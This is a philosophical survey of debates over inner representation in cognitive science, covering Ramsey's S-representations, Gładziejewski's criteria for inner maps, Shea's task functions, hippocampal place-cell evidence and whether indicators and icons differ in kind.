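Ramsey thinks that inner representations explained something in older theories of cognition but explain nothing in many newer ones. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book, Ramsey (2007) compares them with the solid celestial spheres of early astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars circled the earth every night, and a sphere explained why they kept their places relative to one another. Copernicus held that the earth turns and the stars stay still, so his system did not need a sphere to carry them, but he and others kept it anyway. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have likewise kept representations in theories where they explain nothing. He therefore had to say what representations explained in the older theories.

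Those theories treat thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, as an ordinary computer program does. Their defenders usually said that the symbols represent because they are the machine's version of beliefs and desires. Stich had objected in 1983 that a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, so an account of its workings can leave out what they mean. Ramsey thought that defenders who argued in the usual way had no good answer to this. He looked instead at what symbols do in programs that solve problems using a model.

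### Models and stand-ins

In *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework* (2009), the online edition of a chapter from his 2007 book, Ramsey finds two good reasons for saying that a program's inner states represent. One, which Artiga borrowed for his cricket, is that we can't understand how a machine adds unless its states stand for numbers. This also applies to one part of a larger machine. For example, a machine might multiply 4 by 3 by sending 4 and 4 to an adding part, then 8 and 4. Ramsey calls the states that go in and out of that part *IO-representations*. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, doubts that the argument generalises. He says that when we explain a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, the simpler parts are not supposed to deal with the same subject matter as the whole.

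Ramsey's other reason, and the more important one for his book, is that some states are elements of a model or simulation. He calls them *S-representations*. A state is an S-representation of some object if four conditions hold:

1. It belongs to a structure inside the system whose elements bear roughly the same relations to one another as the things in some domain do.
2. It has the place in that structure that the object has in the domain.
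3. The system solves a problem about the domain by operating on the structure.
4. When the system succeeds, it does so because the structure matches the domain.

Conditions 1 and 2 restate the idea of a homomorphism, and the other two concern use. Grush, in his review of Ramsey, mentions the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason with mental models. For example, someone told that a cup is to the left of a plate, and the plate to the left of a jug, might picture the three in a row and see at once that the cup is to the left of the jug.

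S-representations are meant to pass the test that indicators fail. A firing pin carries information about the trigger, but we can explain everything the pin does without mentioning that information. To explain the reasoner's success, however, we have to mention what her model represents. As Sprevak puts Ramsey's argument, it would be mysterious that someone could reach true conclusions about the world by examining the structure of an inner model unless the model's elements represented features of the world. Sprevak adds that "IO" and "S" name two reasons for positing representations rather than two types of them, so one state could qualify on both counts.

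### The family tree

Ramsey's example is a program that works out how two members of a family are related. In a small family with invented names, Ada has two children, Carl and Dora. Carl has a daughter, Eve, and Dora has a son, Finn. The program stores one symbol for each person and a link from each child's symbol to the parent's.

To find how Eve and Finn are related, the program climbs the links from each of their symbols until the two paths meet, which happens at the symbol for Ada. Let *m* and *n* be the number of steps in the two climbs. If both are at least 2, the two people are cousins of degree *d*, and *r* times removed, where:

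d = min(m, n) − 1, and r = |m − n|

Both climbs take two steps, so *d* is 1 and *r* is 0, and the program reports that Eve and Finn are first cousins, a fact nobody had entered. If Eve later has a son, Gus, someone only has to add a symbol for him and link it to hers. The climb from Gus takes three steps and the climb from Finn takes two, so Gus and Finn are first cousins once removed.

A different program could give the same answers by looking them up in a list of every pair. For an ancestor and 99 descendants, the list would need 4,950 entries, whereas the tree needs 99 links. Someone would also have to work out every relationship in the list beforehand. The tree saves this labour because its links branch where the family does, so the program can use the tree in place of the family to work out how any two people are related.

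Ramsey also gives an "opaque" version of the tree, with symbols that are meaningless to an observer. Suppose Eve's symbol is a triangle, Finn's a spiral and Ada's a star, and the program prints "2, 2" instead of "first cousins". An engineer who knew nothing about the family could describe every step. The program starts at the triangle, follows two links to the star, does the same from the spiral, and prints the two totals. This is the kind of account Stich had in mind, and it is a complete description of what happens in the machine.

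The engineer's account explains why the machine prints "2, 2" but not why that is the right answer about Eve and Finn. To explain that, she would have to know that the triangle and the spiral are each two links below the star, and that Eve and Finn are each two generations below Ada. Ramsey concludes that the symbols represent the people whether or not anyone can read them, because the program uses the symbols in place of the people.

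The opaque tree can also be wrong. If someone mistakenly links the spiral to Carl's symbol instead of Dora's, the program will find that Eve and Finn have the same parent and will treat them as brother and sister. Ramsey had complained that Dretske's functions explain only malfunction, as when a dropped gun goes off. Here the error lies in the arrangement of the symbols, while every part of the machine works as it should.

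### Two cars on an S-shaped track

In his last chapter, Ramsey directly compares receptors and S-representations using cars that have to get around an S-shaped track. At first, Car A and Car B have drivers who use different representational strategies. But a driver can treat almost anything as a sign, so these cases do not show whether the car's parts represent anything by themselves. Ramsey therefore replaces the drivers with mechanisms.

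Car A now has rods that stick out towards the walls of the track. When a wall pushes a rod inwards, the rod turns the steering wheel so that the car moves away from that wall. Car B has a groove with the same S shape as the track, and a rudder that moves along it. The front wheels turn to match the rudder's direction.

Suppose that the first bend is 20 metres from the start, that the groove is a hundredth of the size of the track, and that gears move the rudder 1 centimetre for every metre the car travels. The cars would then respond very differently to changes in the track or the starting point:

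| Change | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gets round by touching the walls | Gets round without touching them |
| Someone takes the walls away | Leaves the track at the first bend | Gets round as before |
| Someone replaces the track with its mirror image | Gets round | Turns the wrong way at the first bend |
| The car starts 5 metres too far back | Gets round | Turns 5 metres too early |

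Car A needs to touch a wall at each bend. It can handle many different tracks because nothing inside it is shaped like a particular track. Car B doesn't need the walls, but its groove must match the shape of the track, and the car has to start in the right place.

For Ramsey, Car A's rods are receptors, and they merely pass on a push, like the firing pin. He argues in *Demands on a representational theory* that if such parts counted as representations, explaining a mental capacity by mechanism alone would be "virtually inconceivable". He thinks such an explanation ought to be possible, even if it turned out to be false. Car A is a simple example of what one could look like.

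Ramsey counts the groove in Car B as a representation because it stands in for the track. The car gets round the track by following the groove, which works only because the two have the same shape. The car has no driver, so the groove's role does not depend on anyone reading it as a map.

The example also weakens one of Ramsey's conclusions. He associates S-representations with the older, symbol-processing theories and thinks that newer theories of the brain mostly lack them. But Car B contains no symbols and runs no program. Grush similarly objects that a kind of representation need not belong to one style of theory. He points to models of movement based on control theory, in which part of the brain imitates the body and predicts what a movement will do. By Ramsey's standard these *emulators* are S-representations, even though they don't belong to a symbol-processing theory.

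### Can anything be a model, and of what?

Ramsey considers two common objections to this account and argues that both are unconvincing once we look at how scientists use models to explain cognition. One is that anything can be treated as a model. A passenger could decide that a crack in Car B's windscreen is a map of the track and, with enough ingenuity, match each part of the crack to a stretch of road. If that is enough to make the crack a model, calling something a model describes only how we choose to look at it.

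Ramsey answers that the scientist is claiming that the car steers by the groove, and that the match between groove and track explains why the car gets round. Her claim is not about how we could look at the groove. We can check it. If a mechanic replaces the windscreen, the car drives exactly as before, but if he cuts a groove of a different shape, the car runs into a wall. I think this fully answers the objection as it stands.

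The other objection is that a model fits many domains. Car B's groove has the same shape as a certain bend in a river, and the family tree might match the chain of command in a small firm. Sprevak observes that the letters of his car's registration and his dog's name share a structure, though neither represents the other. Newman's argument implies that such matches are unlimited if any relation counts.

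Here too Ramsey appeals to what the model explains. We ask how a system manages to do something, such as getting round this track, and the groove's match with the river doesn't help answer that. Isaac (2019) gives this reply some support, suggesting that claims of isomorphism in philosophy and science are allegories that operate on two levels with different standards of precision, so a feature of the mathematics does not automatically belong to the claim about representation. Newman showed that sets are easy to match, but it doesn't follow that a car could steer by any of those matches.

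The reply works well for Car B because its wheels are on one particular track. It works less well for the family tree program. Suppose a genealogist and a personnel manager use copies of the same program with the same opaque tree, and both get correct answers. The tree's match with the family explains the genealogist's success, and its match with the firm explains the manager's. The two cases differ in the users' purposes, so the content is derived from those purposes. An animal has no user, so if Ramsey wants its inner models to have original content, something about the animal must determine which task it is performing. Learning or natural selection might do so, but then Ramsey would be appealing to history, as he criticised Dretske for doing.

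Even a definite task may not determine what each part of a model represents. In the family of five, before Gus is born, the two branches of the tree have the same shape. We could swap Carl with Dora and Eve with Finn, and every relation in the tree would still hold, so structure alone can't determine whether the triangle stands for Eve or Finn. The triangle stands for Eve because the program starts from it when someone types "Eve", which is a causal connection rather than a resemblance.

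The example supports Sprevak's suggestion that a model's elements could get their content from their causes. In an online review, *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini goes further and argues that the notion of a model is not robust enough for cognitive science unless something like Dretske's notion of functional indication supports it. Car B partly supports this claim. The groove is useful only if the rudder keeps pace with the car, so that the rudder's position indicates how far along the track the car has gone. Peirce's map needed a landmark or a compass for a similar reason.

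Ramsey can accept this help from indicators because he separates the question of what a state represents from the question of how it functions as a representation. But this separation also limits what his appeal to success can establish. The car's success shows that it uses the groove as a model, and it rules out rivers and dogs' names as what the groove represents. It doesn't show whether the groove represents the middle of the track, one of its walls, or the series of turns a car has to make, because these all have nearly the same structure and any of them could help explain how the car got round.

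### Is the groove only a relay?

At the first bend, the wall presses on a rod in Car A, and the rod turns the wheels. In Car B, the side of the groove presses on the rudder, which turns the wheels. Nothing in Car B examines the groove or draws a conclusion from it. If a push passed from one part to another is only a relay in Car A, it is hard to see why it should be anything more in Car B.

Ramsey's own arguments make this problem worse. In his book, he also criticises the idea that a neural network represents its "know-how" throughout its connections. In his view, the connections merely dispose the network to give the right outputs, and many things have dispositions without representing anything. Car B's groove disposes it to make a certain series of turns. Similarly, the lobes on an engine's camshaft push the valves open in a fixed order. The engine runs only if the pattern of lobes fits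 the movement of the pistons, but few people would say that the camshaft represents the pistons.

Morgan argues that receptors and structural representations are the same thing. He thinks they seem different because philosophers confuse structural representations with the mental models that people use *offline*, to remember or imagine things that are not in front of them. Car B never uses its groove offline. Grush describes S-representations as models for offline reasoning, so by his description the groove would not be one.

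A defender of Ramsey can reply that the two pushes explain different things. The wall that pushes Car A's rod is the wall the car has to avoid, so the push explains both why the wheels turn and why they turn in the right place. In Car B, the push from the groove explains why the wheels turn after 20 metres, but not why 20 metres is the right distance, because the track has not touched the groove or sent it any signal. To explain why the car turns where the track does, we have to mention that the groove and the track have the same shape, and the explanation of Car A includes no fact of this kind.

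The two cars also fail in different ways. If Car A hits a wall, a rod may have stuck or the bend may have been too sharp for it. Car B can hit a wall even when its groove, rudder and wheels all work properly, because the groove bends at 20 centimetres and the track bends at 25 metres. We can say where the groove is wrong and by how much, as we can with an inaccurate map.

I think this reply shows that the groove is more than a relay, because its shape explains something that a push cannot. But it does not show that the groove is a representation, since the camshaft also has to match something and can also be cut wrongly. Ramsey could accept camshafts as very simple models, but he would then be close to the liberal use of "representation" that he set out to resist. He would have a stronger case with a car that carried several grooves and could run its rudder through each before setting off,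 rejecting any that led to a dead end. That car would use its grooves to test roads it had not yet taken, as Craik's animal tries out actions on a small-scale model, and this is much harder to describe as passing on a push.

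## What makes a shared structure do work, 2013–2018

A camshaft matches the movement of an engine's pistons without seeming to represent them. After Ramsey's book, philosophers who favoured icons tried to say more exactly when a match makes something a representation. They agreed that a system has to use the match, and that the system's success has to depend on it. Williams and Colling summarised this as "no representation without exploitation". A correlation or shared structure that meets these conditions is an *exploited correspondence*.

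### Gładziejewski's four requirements

The Polish philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski answered Ramsey's job description challenge by analogy, in papers of 2015 and 2016. Everyone agrees that maps are representations, so an inner state that works as a map works has a recognisable representational job. Facchin, who thinks the answer fails, nevertheless calls it the most demanding account of icons on offer. It has four requirements:

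1. Structural similarity: the vehicle shares structure with its target.
2. Guidance of action: the system uses this shared structure to guide what it does about the target.
3. Decouplability: the vehicle is usable when the target is absent and not acting on the system.
4. Detection of error: the system can find out that the vehicle is wrong.

Suppose a walker uses a printed map to get from a village to a lake. The map is structurally similar to the countryside because its marks correspond to landmarks, and the spacing of the marks follows the spacing of the landmarks. Gładziejewski adopts O'Brien and Opie's loose definition of resemblance, so the map can leave out most of the footpaths and still qualify. But the same relation between marks has to carry the information throughout the map. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, imagines a map that shows some distances by the spacing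 of the towns and others by the colour of their dots. That map would not qualify, and it would be very hard to use.

The map guides the walker if its layout makes a difference to what she does. She sees that the eastern path is shorter on the map, so she takes it. If she had left the map in her bag and followed a signpost, the map's layout would have matched the countryside just as well, but it would not have guided her.

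Gładziejewski distinguishes two degrees of decoupling. A vehicle is *weakly* decoupled if its target is not acting on both the vehicle and whatever uses it. When the walker stands on the shore, light from the lake reaches her eyes, but the lake does not affect her printed map. A vehicle is *strongly* decoupled if the target is not acting on the system at all, as when she plans the walk at home a week earlier. The map must also keep guiding action in these conditions. A map of Tokyo in a drawer in Buenos Aires still represents Tokyo, but it meets the requirement only if someone there can use it to plan a visit.

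Finally, the walker can detect errors in the map. If it shows a bridge and she finds only a river, she concludes that the map is wrong. She can also stop trusting a map that keeps getting her lost. The philosopher Jonny Lee has suggested that an account of icons need not require error detection, but Facchin would keep the requirement because it excludes trivial cases.

It does exclude the camshaft. A badly cut camshaft makes the engine run roughly, but nothing in the engine detects that the lobes are in the wrong places. Car B fails for the same reason, since it would follow a faulty groove into the wall every time. If we added a bumper that switched the car to another groove after a crash, the car would have a crude way of detecting error.

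But a system can be wrong without being able to find out. An insect might migrate once in its life, using an inherited map of the night sky, and die soon after it arrives. If the map is inaccurate, the insect flies to the wrong place and never learns from the mistake. Gładziejewski would have to deny that this insect has a map in its head, even though the map could meet the other three requirements. Error detection is good evidence that a system treats something as a representation, but it seems too strict to require it in every case.

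### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that structural similarity is a cause of success. They relied on an *interventionist* view of causation, according to which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first, while holding other things fixed, would change the second. We can test whether similarity affects success in the same way we test whether fertiliser affects a crop, by varying how similar a map is to the land and counting how often people using it reach their destination.

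Suppose a map shows ten junctions, and each walk passes through four of them, chosen at random. The walker turns as the map directs, and one wrong turn is enough to spoil the walk. If a printer draws some of the junctions wrongly, the proportion of successful walks falls:

| Junctions drawn wrongly | Walks that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 17% |

Printing the map on yellow paper would change the map but not these figures. The printer could also spoil the similarity in several ways, such as putting Rome north of Paris or using one dot for both cities. The argument depends on other things being equal, because a map as large as the country would be perfectly similar to it but useless.

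As with Car B, an explanation of the walker's success has to mention the match between the map and the streets. A sceptic could reply that the ink alone explains it, because the ink makes her turn left instead of right. But if the council rebuilds a junction and the map stays the same, she turns exactly as before and no longer reaches her destination.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the *content* of such a representation is causally relevant. In Facchin's summary, a change to the similarity is itself a change to what the vehicle represents. That is true when the printer redraws a junction on the map, but when the council rebuilds a junction, the map's content stays the same and becomes false. The argument therefore shows more clearly that accuracy matters to success than that content does. This may be enough for Ramsey's purposes, since only something with content can be accurate.

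O'Brien makes the bolder claim that resemblance allows content itself to have effects. The standard picture of computers suggests that it can't. Williams and Colling quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compares a machine that responds directly to meanings to a perpetual motion machine. A computer responds only to the form of its symbols, which usually has nothing to do with their meaning. The pattern of voltages for "cat" is no more like a cat than the pattern for "dog" is. In an icon, form and meaning are connected. The shape of Car B's groove pushes the rudder and also determines whether the groove models the track accurately.

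O'Brien illustrates his claim with Dretske's example of the metal strip in a thermostat. The temperature of the room causes changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature corresponds in an orderly way to the temperature. The furnace would still come on at the right times if the curvature followed the temperature by coincidence, but not if the air warmed the strip without bending it. O'Brien infers that the correspondence explains the thermostat's success, and that the causal connection matters only because it maintains the correspondence. He counts this correspondence as a kind of resemblance, so he thinks Dretske's example works only because Dretske has relied on resemblance without noticing.

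This is a good argument against theories that identify a state's content with its cause. Dretske can answer it better because, as Facchin notes, he defined indication by probabilities rather than causes. The temperature of the unbent strip indicates the temperature of the room, but its curvature indicates nothing, so the curvature stops indicating room temperature exactly when it stops corresponding to it. Indication and correspondence differ only in the lucky strip, where the correspondence is a coincidence, which Dretske did not count as indication and no manufacturer could rely on. O'Brien's argument is also limited, because the curvature alone explains why the furnace comes on, and the correspondence explains only why it comes on *when it should*.

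### Shea on tasks and the processes that fix them

Whether a system succeeds depends on what its task is. Ramsey excluded unwanted contents by asking which task a system was performing, but he had no account of what gives an animal a task when nobody has set one. Nicholas Shea offered such an account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He defines a *task function* as an outcome that a system produces robustly, and produces because of a certain kind of history.

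A system produces an outcome robustly if it can do so in response to different inputs and in different conditions. For example, a rat gets back to its burrow from many parts of a field, even when water blocks its usual path. Robustness is not sufficient, because a marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever we release it. Unlike the marble's reaching the bottom, the rat's getting home helps to explain why it keeps doing so.

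Shea calls the histories that make this difference *stabilising processes*, and he recognises three natural ones. Natural selection may have favoured the rat's ancestors because they got home. The rat may have learned from feedback to repeat the movements that brought it to the burrow. Or getting home may have kept this rat alive to do it again. Deliberate design can also give a machine a task function, but a designer's intentions cannot explain original content.

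A state's content then depends on which of its relations to the world explain how the system performs its task functions. Shea allows these relations to be either correlation or shared structure, so he does not have to choose between indicators and icons. His account of correlation helps with some of the problems Dretske faced. In the frog example, a cell fires mostly for flies but sometimes for pellets, and one of the frog's task functions is to get food. The cell's correlation with flies explains how frogs have managed to get food, and its correlation with pellets does not, so the cell misrepresents when it fires for a pellet.

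The same cell correlates even more closely with a dark patch on the frog's retina. Shea rules out the patch as the content by requiring that a correlation explain success directly. Dark patches matter to feeding only because they usually accompany flies, so the cell's correlation with them explains the frog's success only through its correlation with flies. It is harder to say whether the cell represents flies or food, because both correlations help explain how the frog gets fed.

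Shea adds two conditions on shared structure. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's task functions. He illustrates the first condition with neurons that differ in colour. Suppose some neurons stand for places, and the neurons for nearby places happen to be similar in colour. The colours would form an accurate map, which a scientist with a microscope could use to find her way around the animal's territory. The animal could not use it, because its neurons don't respond to each other's colours.

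Facchin reports another example, the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Suppose a group of vervets has a different call for each of three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators, so that the pitches match the heights. If each monkey simply responds to each call separately, perhaps by climbing a tree or looking up, its behavior doesn't depend on which call is higher. If we swapped the pitches of two calls and retrained the monkeys, they would escape just as well. The pitches therefore do not represent height, though the calls may still represent predators.

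These conditions answer Newman better than Ramsey or Cummins did. Newman showed that we can always find some relation that makes two sets match. Sensitivity limits the relations among the vehicles to those that affect processing, which excludes hue and any numbering we invent. The task functions limit the relations in the world, which excludes relations such as the lengths of the names "York", "Oxford" and "Northampton". Those lengths may fit an animal's firing rates perfectly, but they don't help explain how it gets home.

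Shea's theory makes content depend on history again. Swampman has no task functions when he first walks to the fridge, so Shea faces the same objection as Dretske. Ramsey complained that a history explains only why a part is in place, and Shea can partly answer him. History fixes what counts as success, but a state represents only if its relation to the world also explains how the system succeeds. So a structure that an animal inherited but never uses would have no content, whatever its history.

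### Place cells and the route ahead

The best biological candidate for an inner map is in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells there, in rats. Williams and Colling accept that a single place cell is a reliable indicator of where the rat is, but deny that this explains how the cell functions as a representation. They say it represents as part of a network, whose pattern of *coactivation*, or firing together, follows the layout of the surroundings.

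Suppose four cells respond to four spots, A, B, C and D, in order along a path. Each cell fires in an area that overlaps its neighbours' areas, so as the rat runs along the path, the cells for A and B are often active at nearly the same time, and the cells for A and D are not. Connections between neurons that fire together tend to strengthen. When the rat later sits still, activity in the cell for A will therefore set off the cell for B more readily than it will set off the cell for D, and will usually reach the cell for D only through the cells for B and C. The more readily one cell sets off another, the closer together their spots are.

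This relation consists in the effects that cells have on one another, so it can matter without anyone measuring anything under a microscope. The tissue of the hippocampus itself is not laid out like a map, because neighbouring cells often respond to widely separated spots.

In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster looked for signs that rats use this structure to plan. They trained four rats in an open arena, two metres square, with 36 identical wells in the floor. One well was "home", and it changed from day to day. A rat found a chocolate drink at home, searched the other wells for the next drink, then returned home for another. The rat therefore kept setting off for a place it knew, from starting points it could not predict.

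The experimenters recorded from many place cells at once while the rats moved about, and worked out which part of the arena each cell responded to. When the rats paused, place cells sometimes fired in a sequence that lasted a fraction of a second and traced a path across the arena. Before a rat set off for home, these paths tended to run from where it was sitting towards the home well, and they resembled the route it was about to take, even when the rat had not previously gone home from that starting point that day.

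If each cell only indicated the rat's present position, most of the firing in such a sequence would be an error, since the rat is not at any of the places ahead. The same firing can be accurate as a series of steps in a model of a route. Because the combinations of start and goal were new, the sequence could not be a recording of one earlier run. The network seems to have combined information about different parts of the arena, as a person does when finding a new route on an old map.

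But a match between a sequence and the next run does not prove that the sequence guided the run. The rat might choose its route in some other way, and the hippocampus might merely reflect the choice. Later experiments have strengthened some parts of the case and weakened others. John Widloski and Foster reported in 2022 that when they changed the barriers in an arena, the sequences bent around them, even though the cells mostly kept responding to the same places. This suggests that the sequences depend on which routes a rat can actually take, and not just on where the places are.

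In 2021, however, Anna Gillespie and colleagues gave rats a task in which they had to remember where to go, and found that the sequences before a choice did not predict the choice. The sequences more often represented places where the rats had previously found food or had not been for some time. The researchers concluded that the sequences help to store memories and do not directly guide the next movement. Perhaps the hippocampus does both in different tasks. In either case, a sequence that depicts a route does not by itself show that a rat is planning to take it.

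In 2023, Chongxi Lai and colleagues tested whether rats can activate these cells at will. They connected the rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual arena, so that a rat could move through the arena, or move an object in it, by producing the activity that normally accompanies being somewhere else. The rats reached goals this way. A computer interpreted the activity, so the experiment does not show how other parts of the brain would use it. But it is strong evidence of decouplability, since the rats could produce and maintain activity for places they were not in.

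### Whether anyone has observed an icon in the brain

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) claim that neuroscientists can now observe inner representations and change them to see what happens. They reject the usual philosophical view that representations are things a theory *posits* to explain behaviour, as physicists posited atoms before anyone could detect one. They compare representations with neurons instead. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether nerve fibres formed one continuous net or belonged to separate cells, and better stains and microscopes eventually settled the question. Piccinini repeats the claim that representations can be observed in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*.

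They set three criteria for a sensory representation. A signal must carry information about something outside the system, it must belong to a systematic mapping between similar signals and similar outside states, and the system must use the signal to guide behaviour. One of their examples is MT, an area of the visual cortex in which almost every cell responds most strongly to movement in a particular direction. When experimenters stimulated MT cells tuned to one direction, monkeys tended to respond as if what they saw was moving that way. When experimenters chemically silenced the area, the monkeys became much worse at judging movement but not at other visual tasks.

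Thomson and Piccinini also discuss states that outlast the stimulus. In one task, a monkey stares at a central point while a spot flashes somewhere on a screen, and several seconds later it must move its eyes to where the spot was. Many cells in its prefrontal cortex keep firing during the delay. The firing might represent either the spot or the coming eye movement, so experimenters sometimes rewarded the monkeys for looking in the opposite direction. In that version, activity depended on where the spot had been in 59 per cent of the cells and on the eye movement in 25 per cent. Damage to the area made monkeys worse at looking towards remembered spots, but they could still look towards spots that stayed on the screen.

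In another experiment, researchers marked the neurons that were active while an animal explored a chamber. They later reactivated those neurons while shocking the animal's feet elsewhere. When the animal returned to the original chamber, it froze, although it had never been shocked there. The philosophical debate needs this sort of intervention, since the researchers changed an inner state that concerned an absent place and altered what the animal later did there.

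These experiments show much more than that the brain responds to things. But calling what the experimenters observed a representation requires Thomson and Piccinini's criteria as well as the recordings, and Ramsey would question whether those criteria are strict enough. The criteria also do not require an icon. Thomson and Piccinini's definition of a sensory representation is close to Dretske's and relies mainly on information and function. It requires a mapping between a range of signals and a range of outside states, but does not require the brain to use the relations *among* the signals. Thomson and Piccinini also leave aside the representation of space, which offers the most promising evidence for inner maps.

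Facchin argues that neuroscience has not found any icons. He is arguing against philosophers, including Williams and Colling, who think that inner maps are real parts of the brain's machinery. If they are, he replies, researchers should be able to observe them. He asks whether any known pattern of neural activity meets Gładziejewski's requirements.

He starts with the response of a single neuron. An icon needs parts that stand for parts of its target, but a burst of firing has no obvious parts of this kind. Neuroscientists do not say, for example, that the first spike in a burst represents the left end of a line. At best, a single neuron's response is one element of an icon.

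The maps on the surface of the brain are the obvious larger candidates. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of what an animal sees. In the strips of cortex that deal with touch and movement, neighbouring areas mostly correspond to neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin denies that the brain uses this similarity, even though it is easy to see in a diagram. If we could move the neurons around while keeping all their connections and responses the same, the animal would behave the same way. The spatial arrangement may save wiring or energy, but it has no more effect on the animal's behaviour than the hue of Shea's neurons.

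Both sides cite an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who gave rats infrared sensors and connected the sensors to the part of the cortex that processes touch. In some rats, the connections followed the cortex's map of the body, so that a forward-facing sensor fed the area for the head. In others, they did not. Facchin reports that all the rats eventually learned to find the light, but those whose connections followed the map learned faster. Thomson and Piccinini emphasise that scrambling the connections after a rat has learned to use the sensors leaves it disoriented.

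The two findings are compatible. A rat that has learned to turn left when certain cells fire will turn the wrong way if those cells begin to respond to light on the right, wherever they are in the cortex. The rat relies on a stable connection between each cell and a direction, which is the sort of thing an indicator provides. The other rats learned more slowly, which suggests that an orderly arrangement helps, but Facchin can reasonably say that a map that matters only during training does not guide the trained animal.

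Place cells are a harder case for Facchin. Their coactivation affects what other cells do, and he accepts that this seems to meet the requirement of guidance. He objects that the cells do not correspond one to one with places, since experimenters have found that they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. He compares such a cell to a dot on a map that stands for both Rome and Paris. A map with one such dot can still be a map if the rest of it is in order, but Facchin thinks it is no longer a map if nearly every dot stands for several things.

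A defender can answer that a pattern of activity across many cells, rather than a single cell, represents a place. Suppose one cell responds to the north corner and to the smell of banana, and another to the north corner and to the sound of a bell. Each is ambiguous, but if both fire in a quiet arena with no fruit, the north corner is by far the most likely explanation. Pfeiffer and Foster could reconstruct paths from many cells together even though no single cell would have been reliable.

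Facchin also objects to this move, because different patterns in the same group of neurons occur at different times, and he holds that the parts of a vehicle have to exist together, as the marks on a map do. This seems too strict. The notes of a tune never sound together, but a listener can still respond to their order, and the brain might likewise respond to the order in which patterns occur. The connections that make one pattern follow another exist all at once. Facchin doubts that connections can be icons, because each may contribute to storing many different things. But if a brain can separate these contributions when it uses them, the overlap need not prevent it from exploiting the connections' structure.

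His case against the cortical maps is therefore much stronger than his case against the hippocampus. But even for the hippocampus, most of the evidence concerns which cells fire and in what order, whereas Gładziejewski and Shea require that the rat's success depend on the relation among the cells. The most direct test would be to weaken or rearrange the connections between place cells while leaving each cell's response to its own place intact. If the rat then took worse routes to a goal it remembered, its success would depend on the shared structure. If it found its way as well as before, coactivation would not matter to its navigation.

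## Whether indicators and icons differ in kind, 2014–2026

Since 2014, several philosophers have argued that indicators share structure with what they indicate, just as icons do, and that the two are not different kinds of representation. As a car uses up its petrol, for example, the needle of the fuel gauge moves steadily across the dial, so the order of its positions matches the order of the fuel levels. A map is supposed to be an icon because it matches a place in a similar way. If these philosophers are right, Ramsey cannot accept inner models as representations while dismissing receptors as relays.

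### How much structure a detector shares

Suppose the column of a glass thermometer is 2 cm long at 10 degrees Celsius, 4 cm at 20 degrees and 6 cm at 30 degrees. The mapping from lengths to temperatures is f(L) = 5L. It is a homomorphism, because longer columns go with higher temperatures:

whenever L₁ > L₂, f(L₁) > f(L₂)

The mapping also preserves the ratios of the gaps, so anyone who compares the three lengths can tell that 20 degrees is halfway between the other two temperatures.

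A frost alarm rings when the temperature is below zero and is silent otherwise. "Louder than" among its states corresponds to "colder than" among the conditions, so there is a homomorphism too, but a minimal one. With only two states, the alarm can't show whether a gap is large or small, because there is no second gap to compare it with.

A map of ten towns has 45 pairs of marks, each with its own distance. A thermometer marked at ten temperatures also has 45 pairs, but anyone who knows the nine gaps between neighbouring marks can work out the rest by addition. Distances on a map do not add up like this because the direct line between two towns is usually shorter than the way through a third, which is why a traveller can use a map to find short cuts.

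The definition of a homomorphism sets no minimum amount of structure, however, and the frost alarm satisfies it as strictly as the map does. Morgan builds his argument on this point. For icons, he uses a definition by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, according to which an inner system represents an outer one if three conditions hold:

1. The inner system is homomorphic with the outer one.
2. Causal relations between the two set up and maintain the homomorphism, so that changes in the outer system affect the inner one.
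3. The inner system can guide the animal's behaviour towards the outer one.

Morgan uses Dretske's account of indicators, in which a state represents a condition if it depends on that condition and has come to guide behaviour because of that dependence. These requirements are much like Gallistel's conditions about causes and behaviour, so the only apparent difference is that Gallistel also requires a homomorphism. Morgan's key premise is that any state that varies reliably with a condition already meets this requirement, because relations among the state's possible values match relations among the condition's values. Whatever satisfies one definition therefore satisfies the other.

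Morgan supports the premise with the theory of measurement, in which an instrument can measure a quantity only if the two are homomorphic. Fruit flies have cells whose activity varies with the temperature and helps the flies avoid extreme heat, and these cells share structure with temperature just as a thermometer does. A car's oil light has fewer states than its fuel gauge, but to him this only makes it a less discriminating instrument. He accepts that some homomorphisms are much richer than others, but sees no reason to think that a state represents only if its homomorphism is rich enough.

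His main example is the circadian clock, a chemical mechanism in almost all organisms that repeats its cycle about every 24 hours. Daylight keeps it in step with the sun. Gallistel and Dretske both used it as an example of representation, each in his own sense of the term. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, uses its clock to turn its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and can do this for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis* plants use theirs to prepare a chemical defence overnight against the insects that eat them.

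By contrast, a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years has a clock with a period of 47 hours. The clock still helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but it no longer tracks anything outside the fish, so it represents nothing by either definition. Morgan concludes that an account of icons needs a causal condition as much as an account of indicators needs a homomorphism.

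Other defenders of icons need not accept this causal condition. Ramsey counts the groove in his Car B as a representation, but it does not meet Gallistel's second condition because it would stay the same if someone moved the track. So not every icon is an indicator, unless we build indication into the definition of an icon. Morgan's converse claim, that every indicator shares some structure with what it indicates, is much harder to deny.

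### From a spring scale to a switch

In *Structural and indicator representations*, Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) defend the same claim with a series of spring scales. One spring grows 1 cm longer each time the load reaches another whole gram, so loads of 1.2 and 1.9 grams stretch it equally. Another stretches only at every 2 grams, another at every 4, and so on, up to a spring that stretches just once, when the load reaches 100 kilograms. That last spring is in effect a switch that indicates whether the load weighs at least 100 kilograms.

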